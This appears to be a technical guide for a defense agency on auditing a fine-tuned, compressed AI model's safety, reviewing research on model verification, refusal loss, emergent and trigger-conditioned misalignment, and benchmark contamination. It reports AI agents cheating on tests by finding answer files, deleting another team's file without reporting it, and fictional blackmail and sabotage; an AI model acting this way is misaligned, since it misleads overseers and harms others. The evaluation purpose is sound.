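A customer who uses a model on the vendor's servers, as in OpenAI's classified cloud deployment, usually cannot read the weight files and can only send questions and study the answers. Asking the model what it is does not help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models could usually name their family and developer, but their answers about size or precision were right less than 5 percent of the time. A one-line system prompt often made models from other companies identify themselves as Meta's Llama.

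Statistical comparison is more reliable. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The tester takes 25 prompts, each of which asks for the continuation of a passage from Wikipedia. A trusted reference copy and the service under test each produce about ten answers per prompt, with the same settings and at most 50 tokens per answer. That makes 250 answers from each side. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If S is the average count, the result is

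D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

When both sides run the same model, answers from different sides are as similar as answers from the same side, so D is close to zero. Suppose answers from the same side agree at six positions on average, and answers from different sides agree at five. Then D = 6 + 6 − 10 = 2.

Chance alone could also produce a value above zero. To allow for this, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ. A service running the stated model will therefore fail about one test in 20.

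Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a hidden statistical pattern). With 250 answers from each of the two models being compared, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent. The method was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were not. It always detected replacement by an unrelated model, but its detection rate was about 75 percent for some pairs within the Llama family.

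They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive single check cost 93 cents. One company, Together AI, had disclosed that it used quantization, but its services passed every test. A pass is therefore weak evidence against compression. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

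The evidence conflicts on 8-bit compression, the kind used in the analysts' assistant. Gao and colleagues included 8-bit models among the changes that their test detected well. Cai and colleagues used the same similarity measure and found detection rates below 20 percent for smaller models, often close to the 5 percent expected from chance. Detection was better for larger models but fell to chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Programs trained to recognize a model's style also did no better than guessing, although they can tell unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time. The agency should therefore not rely on either paper's figures. It can run the test on 16-bit and 8-bit copies of one model and measure how often it detects the difference.

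Later work has extended these methods without removing the uncertainty. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes experiments with compression, fine-tuning, jailbreaking (getting around a model's refusals) and full replacement. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a formula for the number of queries a tester needs when a service substitutes another model only part of the time:

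m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of queries that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution, and δ is the accepted risk of missing it. If all queries go to the substitute and one answer in ten reveals it, a 5 percent risk of missing it requires about 30 queries. If only a tenth of the queries go to the substitute, the number rises to about 300. In the paper's experiments, q depended on both the prompts and the model. With the right prompts, the test could detect compression from 16 bits to 4, but it missed small changes in temperature.

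If the interface returns the probability of each token, testers can compare these probabilities with those from a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software method and found it sensitive enough to detect compression. However, testers need access to a reference copy, and the probabilities vary somewhat between chips and serving programs. In March 2025, OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. A government buyer could negotiate to receive more of them.

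None of these comparisons can certify a service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the Gao test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, cautions that a pass covers only the questions in the sample. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the right model. A failed test does not show what caused the difference or which version is safer.

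A defense buyer can also save a few hundred answers from the version that passed its tests and compare later answers with those, keeping the system prompt and library fixed. This is more useful than comparing the analysts' assistant with the public version, which would only confirm that they differ, as the agency already knows.

### Testing through the same route as the users

Even with the right weights, testers can test the wrong system if their questions reach the model by a different route from users' questions. A dispute over the US midterm elections is an example. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that put common voter questions to seven AI services. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9 percent of a sample of October's answers on voting logistics were inaccurate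 or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the responses NPR published on November 2. An Anthropic spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own programs to a model. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

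Companies have raised this objection before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google responded to an earlier test by saying their consumer chatbots would best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the chatbot before the API.

The objection is reasonable in principle. Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on its consumer site to improve answers to requests for voting advice, and a developer's program does not automatically include those instructions. The chatbot can also search the web, and in Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models did so for 92 and 95 percent of questions about the midterms. But if the consumer site's answers were comparable, inactive safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate. The nonprofit's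 reply is hard to assess because its comparison was internal, and Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been inactive.

Sending the same questions through both routes on the same day and publishing the paired answers would have largely settled the matter. The agency can do this with the analysts' assistant. Its testers will probably want to send thousands of questions by script, which could bypass the system prompt, the filters or the document library. They should repeat a sample through the interface the analysts use and record which route produced each result.

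### The completed record for the analysts' assistant

The table shows what the agency's change record might contain at the time of installation. All the details are invented.

| Layer | Public version | Defense version | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Release of March 3, 2026, with 70 billion weights | Same release, under license | Contractor's starting file matches the vendor's signed hash. Version date in the published test report: unknown |
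| Fine-tuning | None after release | 40,000 classified reports with summaries, used to train an add-on that the contractor merged into the weights | Data card, signed training log and hashes. No government observer at the training run |
| Precision | 16-bit, 140 gigabytes | 8-bit, 70 gigabytes | Agency repeated the compression and got the same hash |
| Refusal policy | Vendor's standard rules | Extra training to answer questions about weapons, attacks and military targets, with refusals on making chemical and biological weapons meant to stay | Written list of request types. Training examples and separate refusal counts: unknown |
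| System prompt | Vendor's own text | Two pages on the analyst's role, sources and classification markings | Full text and hash. Prompt in the vendor's tests: unknown |
| Filters and monitoring | Vendor's filters and account monitoring | Government filters, with a weekly review of local logs | Configuration file and hash. No error rates yet |
| Retrieval | None | 1.2 million classified documents, eight passages per question | Index dated October 1, 2026. List of people who can add documents: incomplete |
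| Tools and permissions | Web search and running code | Library search only, read-only | Administrator tried to alter a file and failed |
| Serving software | Vendor's cloud | Contractor's server program on an air-gapped network, with a lower input limit | Signed installation package, settings file and hash. Vendor's temperature setting: unknown |

The agency began with a list of six changes. The record also includes a new system prompt, the loss of web search and code execution, and a lower limit on input length. The contractor may not have thought these worth mentioning, but an analyst who pastes in a long report could exceed the input limit on the first day.

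The most serious gap is in the refusal policy. The contractor intended to keep the refusals on chemical and biological weapons, but the agency cannot tell whether the contractor succeeded without the training examples or separate counts. The agency should ask for both before installation and test those refusals itself even if it receives them. The vendor can probably supply the missing version date in one email. Until it does, the agency cannot be sure that the published 2 percent compliance rate refers to the model its contractor started from.

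## How much behavior shifts when a model is modified

The change record lists how the analysts' assistant differs from the public version, but not how much each difference affects its behavior. Researchers have estimated this for fine-tuning, refusal changes and compression, usually by changing one thing in a model and giving the original and the altered copy the same questions. Most used downloadable models with 1 to 8 billion weights, which take little computing power to train repeatedly. The assistant has 70 billion weights, and public research cannot use classified reports, so the results can help the agency decide what to test first but do not predict what it will find.

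### Fine-tuning on harmless material

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets weakened its safety training, though less than malicious data did. They also pointed out that vendors' safeguards at the time restricted what a finished model would do but did not cover customers who could train it further. Later experiments have repeated the basic finding on newer models.

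*SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, and reports tests of four models. The researchers trained each model on harmless examples for one *epoch* (one pass through the data), then averaged its refusal rates over seven sets of test requests. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
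|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0.0 | −4.6 |
| Computer code | −29.2 | −64.5 | −22.9 | −0.3 |
| General instructions | −39.9 | −44.2 | −26.4 | −31.1 |
| Medicine | −23.8 | −15.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the size of the drop can't be predicted from the model or the training subject alone. Training on code barely affected one model but removed most of another's refusals. Each combination was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Scores also depend heavily on the test used. After medical training, the larger Llama model scored 79.5 percent on one set of requests and 22.1 percent on another.

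A general safety test can also miss damage in the area where people will use the model. In a case study from the same paper, researchers trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On requests that invited unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3 percent to zero, and the share of answers that cited protected traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. The lending percentages would fit a set of only 24 prompts, in which case the assistant lost just two refusals. The rise in answers citing protected traits is better evidence, and it suggests that the agency should write safety questions about intelligence work instead of relying on a vendor's general set.

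Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), at a Canadian government laboratory, reached a milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models on five harmless datasets for five epochs, with several settings for each. They then asked every version 1,840 unsafe questions and counted harmful answers using Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The number of harmful answers generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both models with 8 billion weights ended close to where they had started, the one with 4 billion ended safer, and only the one with 1 billion ended less safe.

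The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. *SafeTune* stopped training after one epoch, which is about where the Canadian team saw the most harm. It also measured refusals, while the Canadian team mainly measured harmful answers, and a model can stop refusing without saying anything dangerous. The number of epochs in the contractor's training log is worth checking because it could account for much of the difference between a mild result and an alarming one.

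Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a fault in the measurement. Models they had trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the automatic judge, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The models had lost some of their ability to converse, and this was counted as a loss of safety. An agency can catch this error by having someone read a sample of the answers.

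Models released for specialist work show similarly mixed effects. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that the UltraMedical family of medical models was consistently safer after its medical training, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. There is less evidence for defense models. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French competition entry that adapted a small Mistral model to defense, concludes that the model gained defense knowledge and kept or improved its general abilities. That is encouraging about usefulness, but a model's refusals can change independently of its abilities. In a second *SafeTune* case study, a clinical assistant kept its score on a medical exam while its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell by 29.5 points.

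Training the analysts' assistant on 40,000 reports with summaries could leave its refusals nearly intact or remove a large share of them. The evidence does not favor either outcome strongly enough for the agency to skip the test.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to questions unrelated to the training data. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions. For example, it said that AI should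 enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For a fine-tuned version of the later GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent.

Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. The paper concludes that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. Other models, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but did not show the same broad misbehavior. The models that became misaligned after training on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. A test that only counts refusals could therefore pass a model that gives malicious advice to people who asked for nothing harmful.

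The effect also appears outside code and OpenAI's models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model the same size as the assistant's, on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with eight downloadable models and 13 training sets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

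shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that a behavior that rose from 20 to 60 percent of answers would have a shift of 0.5. The average over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Size did not predict the result. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect confusion and not malice.

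The two newest models shifted least, possibly because developers have become better at preventing the problem. The team has another explanation for the lowest score, which was Qwen3.8-27B's. They trained add-ons instead of the full weights, and the add-on for this model left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. They also trained each combination only once, so another run could produce a somewhat different ranking.

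For 12 of the datasets, the team trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The behavior of these models hardly shifted. This is the most reassuring result for the agency, because a set of accurate summaries resembles the good answers much more than the bad ones. Training on accurate examples seems unlikely to make a model malicious, though it can make the model refuse less often.

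The effect of training a model to reduce its refusals is less clear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) warns that a hypothetical defense ministry that did this could end up with a model that "actively seeks to deceive users". In experiments by Betley and colleagues, however, models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. A loss of intended refusals is more likely, but deception would be worse. It is worth testing for with a few hundred questions, because the agency has not seen the assistant's training examples on weapons and attacks.

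The same two papers differ on whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which draws on more than a million model responses, reports that early stopping usually avoids misalignment while keeping the new skill. In one example, a model trained for 40 steps became misaligned, but the version from step 8 could do the task and was not misaligned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be enough, because in their runs the model was still improving at its task after misalignment began to appear. Stopping early could also be a mistake with harmless data, because the Canadian team found the most harm from such data in the first two epochs. The safest approach is for the contractor to save several versions during training and test each one.

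### Misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts

A contractor might try to fix a misaligned model by adding good examples to its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this can hide the problem without removing it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1 percent. But when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python code, models trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1. Some misbehavior remained when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code. Misbehavior also survived later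 training on 10,000 good examples.

In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and every fish recipe contained something poisonous. When fish recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o answered general questions normally. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

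The researchers planted these examples deliberately, and a classified archive is unlikely to contain thousands of malicious summaries by accident. Ordinary errors are a smaller worry. Betley and colleagues cite one experiment in which incorrect answers written by people had broad effects, but these effects mostly came with incoherent text, which testers would notice. But an insider or a foreign agency could plant malicious examples, and 5 percent of the assistant's training set is 2,000 reports. The agency using the assistant can allow for this with little effort by putting some of its safety questions in the format of the classified reports, with the same headings and markings. A standard public test would not include such questions.

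### Refusals on military questions

The most direct evidence on a military model comes from EdgeRunner AI, which develops models for the armed forces. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write realistic questions that soldiers often need answered but that a model might treat as unsafe. The team put the resulting 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

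OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model with about 20 billion weights, refused 97.0 percent of the queries. EdgeRunner 20B, which the company made by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on military material, refused 96.7 percent. The company then modified EdgeRunner 20B to remove refusals, and the rate fell to 29.0 percent. Scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 50 to 49.

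The military fine-tuning had no visible effect on refusals, since the difference between 97.0 and 96.7 percent is less than one query. The deliberate change lowered the refusal rate by almost 68 points. With 221 queries, chance could account for about 6 points either way in the final figure, far too little to explain the fall. Both steps altered the weights of the same model, and a supplier could truthfully describe either as adapting it for military use. The agency therefore needs a separate entry in the change record for each step, and results from before and after each one.

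The fine-tuning result also shows how hard it is to generalize from small models. *SafeTune*'s harmless training cut refusals in almost every case, while EdgeRunner's training left them unchanged. gpt-oss-20b's refusals may have been unusually firm to begin with, or the veterans' queries may be so likely to trigger a refusal that a moderate weakening would not show up. The company's other military model, built from Mistral Small 3.2, refused only 33.8 percent, but the comparison does not include the unmodified Mistral model, so it cannot show whether the training or the starting model was responsible.

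The starting model can affect behavior as much as the modification does. Among the public models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5 percent and returned a blank response to another 12.8 percent. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blanks to filters running outside the model, and this is one of the few published hints of how much changing the filters could affect responses.

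The veterans chose these queries because models were likely to refuse them, so the rates are a poor guide to rates on an average working day. Two larger sets of queries written by AI models gave different rates but ranked the models in a broadly similar order. The scoring was partly automatic. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and an AI judge classified only the responses that contained one, so an evasive response without any of those phrases would count as an answer.

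A more important limit is that all 221 queries were meant to be legitimate. The company argues that a military model must never refuse a legitimate query, and aims for zero refusals. But the results cannot confirm that the analysts' assistant still refuses to help make chemical and biological weapons. To test that, the agency needs a second set of requests, all of which the assistant should refuse.

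### Quantization and the laws of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying figures on compression. Models recommended a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios include legal constraints, such as a military target beside a protected building. The compliance score is the number of legally acceptable decisions divided by the number of points at which the law limited the choice. A separate score from 0 to 1 measures the military quality of the decision.

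The team tested nine models but compressed only the three smallest, which are meant to run on computers in the field. The table gives the share of decisions that complied with the laws of war, with the quality score in brackets.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% (0.17) | 19.0% (0.15) | 7.5% (0.10) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% (0.22) | 23.5% (0.18) | 12.0% (0.12) |
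| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% (0.19) | 27.0% (0.18) | 14.5% (0.15) |

When compressed to 8 bits, the precision of the analysts' assistant, each model's legal compliance fell by about a third, while the quality of its decisions fell much less. Li and colleagues infer that compression damages ethical limits more than general ability. If that held for large models, a program that checked only a compressed model's usefulness would miss the main harm.

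There are several reasons for caution. A rough 95 percent margin for a percentage p from n independent decisions is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If each scenario supplied one decision, the margin of error would be about 8 points on Llama's 31.0 percent and about 10 on its 12-point fall, so the fall would be only slightly larger than chance could produce. This calculation is approximate because the score counts legal constraints, not scenarios, and the same scenarios appear at each precision. Chance is a less likely explanation given that all three models' scores fell. But all six steps in the table are between 11.5 and 12.5 points, closer together than one would expect from samples of this size, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment.

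AI models also did the scoring, using checklists written by three military lawyers. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 decided each legal point by majority vote. The checklists leave less room for opinion than an open question, but all three judges were among the nine models under test. This is a problem for the overall ranking, though less so for the comparison of small models at different precisions.

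The choice of models is the biggest limit on what the agency can conclude. Even at full precision, the three small models broke the law in more than 60 percent of cases, so no responsible official would let them recommend targets. The six larger models complied between 75.6 and 92.0 percent of the time, but the team ran them only through the developers' cloud services and did not test them compressed. The results do not show that a model with 70 billion weights would lose 12 points at 8 bits.

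### Studies that find little loss at 8 bits

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found much smaller effects from the same amount of compression. Kaya tested three small models, including Llama-3.2-3B, which *WARBENCH* also covers. Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first few words of a compliant reply, to see how easily the model would continue. The 8-bit copies produced harmful content at nearly the same rate as the originals; the changes ranged from −1.2 to +0.7 points, which chance could explain. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the change for the Llama model was −1.3 points, also within chance.

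Individual answers were much less stable than the rates. Between 65 and 93 percent of the 8-bit replies differed in wording from the original's, and for 3 to 10 percent of requests, the verdict on the reply changed between harmful and harmless. These verdict changes went in both directions and nearly canceled out. An official who sees one alarming answer from the compressed model should ask for the overall rate before blaming the compression.

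*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression, with models of up to about 7 billion weights. In the 8-bit versions, the refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, changed by at most 2.6 points.

These findings do not necessarily contradict *WARBENCH*. Compression might do less harm to refusals, which are often determined in the first few words of a reply, than to tasks that take more reasoning, such as spotting a hospital in a long description of a battle. The studies also used different compression software. Two studies suggest that small models still refuse after 8-bit compression, and one suggests that their legal judgment deteriorates.

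For large models, the available results measure ability. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes work by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Storing the models' numbers as 8-bit integers lowered test scores by 1 to 3 percent. FP8, an 8-bit format that covers a wider range of values, caused no measurable loss. *Sable* (2026) gives similar figures for a model with 32 billion weights, which lost at most 0.2 points on a test of general knowledge and 0.4 on school mathematics. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), FP8 versions of Qwen3 models with 14 to 235 billion weights did no worse than the originals on office tasks that required tools, and the smaller ones did slightly better.

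*Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that most 8-bit versions stayed within 2.5 percent of the original model's accuracy and that larger models generally tolerated compression better than small ones. This is another reason to doubt that the losses in *WARBENCH* would carry over in full to the assistant.

Models compressed to the same bit count can differ in accuracy. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) describes a common 8-bit recipe that clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B and a modified 8-bit recipe that restored it. The compression settings in the change record are therefore more informative than the label "8-bit".

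### Less predictable results at 4 bits

An agency short of hardware may want to use 4-bit precision, which would shrink the assistant's weights to about 35 gigabytes. Refusals change much more at 4 bits, and the direction varies by model. In Kaya's experiments, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0, but it also refused more harmless requests, so the drop was not a real gain in safety. When its reply began with compliant words, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0.

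Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors shifted the two models in both directions, with an average effect near zero. When Kaya reversed the actual rounding errors, the estimated effect reversed too. The specific pattern of rounding errors seems to determine the outcome, which explains why a different 4-bit format had no such effect on either model. A buyer therefore can't apply a result from one 4-bit file to another, even when both come from the same original model.

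Kadadekar found larger losses. Of 11 versions made with two popular 4-bit methods, seven refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often. The measured quality of their text stayed stable or improved, so users would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Changes in combination

Most of these experiments changed one thing at a time, but the assistant's contractor changed several, and the effects may not add up. For example, fine-tuning could leave a model so close to the line between answering and refusing that a rounding error too small to matter in the original pushes it across. Kaya also cites Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly after compression. A safety test of the fine-tuned 16-bit model would miss both problems, so the agency should test the final 8-bit file.

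The table puts the changes side by side. "Points" are percentage points.

| Change | Typical size of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Refusals fall by 0 to 6 points after training on mathematics and usually by 15 to 45 after other subjects. One military fine-tune showed no change | Moderate. Several teams found losses, but mainly in small models, and longer training may reverse them |
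| Fine-tuning on harmful or deceptive examples | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rise from zero to between 20 and 50 percent in strongly affected models, and hardly at all in others | Strong that the effect exists, weak as a forecast for any one model |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | Refusals of military queries fall from 96.7 to 29.0 percent, with a 2 percent relative loss on other tasks | Strong for the one model tested. No evidence on refusals that should remain |
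| Replacing the vendor's filters | Possibly up to 13 percent of military queries | Weak. Researchers inferred it from blank responses |
| Compression to 8 bits, effect on ability | A loss of 0 to 3 percent with a suitable recipe | Strong, and includes large models |
| Compression to 8 bits, effect on safeguards | Refusals move by less than 3 points. Compliance with the laws of war falls by about 12 | Moderate for refusals, weak for legal compliance. Small models only |
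| Compression to 4 bits | From 68 points fewer refusals to 10 points less compliance with jailbreaks, depending on the model and method | Strong that results vary, but only in small models. No reliable way to predict the direction |

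## Deciding which public test results still count

A vendor's safety report can contain dozens of scores, and the agency has no time to repeat every test. Some scores probably still hold for the analysts' assistant, while others depend on safeguards that the contractor removed. *Transfer* is the extent to which a result from one version or setting holds for another. The agency can make a first judgment about transfer by checking each score against the change record, and then run its own tests where the published scores don't appear to transfer.

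### What has to match

A published score comes from testing one model under certain conditions, on a sample of tasks, with a particular measure of success. It supports a claim about the defense version only if all four match how analysts will use the assistant.

A shared brand name is poor evidence that two models behave alike. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cheat by taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring rule. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs on the same test, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

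The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8. But a gap of almost 55 points between two Google models is far too large to be due to chance. The models are from different generations, so the gap does not measure the effect of fine-tuning or compression, but it shows why the agency needs the exact version identifier before it reads any score.

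The ranking also depends on the test, so a good result on one kind of safety test is weak evidence about another. Google's newest models were among the most resistant when Gray Swan tested models with hostile instructions hidden in documents, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less.

Test conditions can change the results even when the weights are identical. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that under another name the model acts less like its safety-trained character and more like the AIs of science fiction. If that is right, a contractor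 could make the assistant more likely to misbehave just by renaming it in the system prompt.

The same team traced much of Claude 4's misbehavior to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chat. That training had been enough for models used for chat, but not for models that used tools. A score from a chat test may likewise not hold once the model can use tools.

For military buyers, a common weakness of public tests is the choice of tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has crowded out discussion of intelligence, surveillance and targeting, the uses closest to actual military deployments. A vendor's report may cover biological weapons at length without addressing whether the model confuses two ships with similar names.

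Finally, the measure has to capture what the user cares about. In the military refusal study by FitzGerald and colleagues, the model MiniMax M2 refused 69.7 percent of the veterans' queries and answered only 8.7 percent. It deflected most of the rest by giving a vague reply or changing the subject. A deflection is no more useful to a soldier than a refusal, so the refusal rate alone understates how often the model failed to help.

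### Scores that overstate what a model can do

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. The model can then score well by repeating answers, but it will score lower on new questions. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. To cheat, they searched the internet for published solutions and read answer files in the test's infrastructure, which inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Forbidding these methods and warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent,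 but stricter instructions made four models cheat more.

If a model got part of its score by finding solutions online, it will lose that part on an air-gapped network, even if its weights are unchanged. The agency should ask the vendor whether the model had web access during each test and whether anyone checked the successful runs for cheating.

An audit can still miss many cases of cheating. Kouremetis reports that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to read the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

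Developers can also raise a score without copying any questions, by training on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately with Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved in 22 percent of the test's dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent. Such training did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

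Another training set contained conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model advised them, so it looked quite different from the test. It gave the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. Two models can therefore have the same low score although one of them behaves much worse outside the test, and a buyer can't tell from the score alone which one the vendor is selling. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect but removes little of it.

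The contractor could cause the same problem if it saw the agency's safety questions, so these belong in the independent test set that developers never receive.

Secret test questions are the usual remedy. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that tests volunteers' models on data the developers have not seen. Every model gets the same data and scoring, so buyers can compare the results. The first three tasks involve analyzing images, so the platform cannot yet help an agency that is buying a text assistant. The agency probably could not submit its own assistant anyway, because training on classified reports is likely to make the weights classified too. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a draft about AI evaluations, including from procurement specialists who read evaluation reports.

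Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents the agency from running them on the assistant. An open test is more likely to be contaminated, but the agency can repeat it on a closed network within hours. Because the agency mainly needs to know whether the score changed, an open test with a somewhat inflated score can be more useful for judging transfer than an uncontaminated one that only its creator can run.

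### A procedure for marking each result

The agency can take every published result through the same steps and mark it as usable, usable after a spot check, or void.

1. Write down the claim that the result should support, in terms of the analysts' work. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to check. "The assistant refuses to help make nerve agents" is specific enough.
2. Confirm that the vendor tested the release that the contractor started from. If the vendor can't confirm this, mark the result void.
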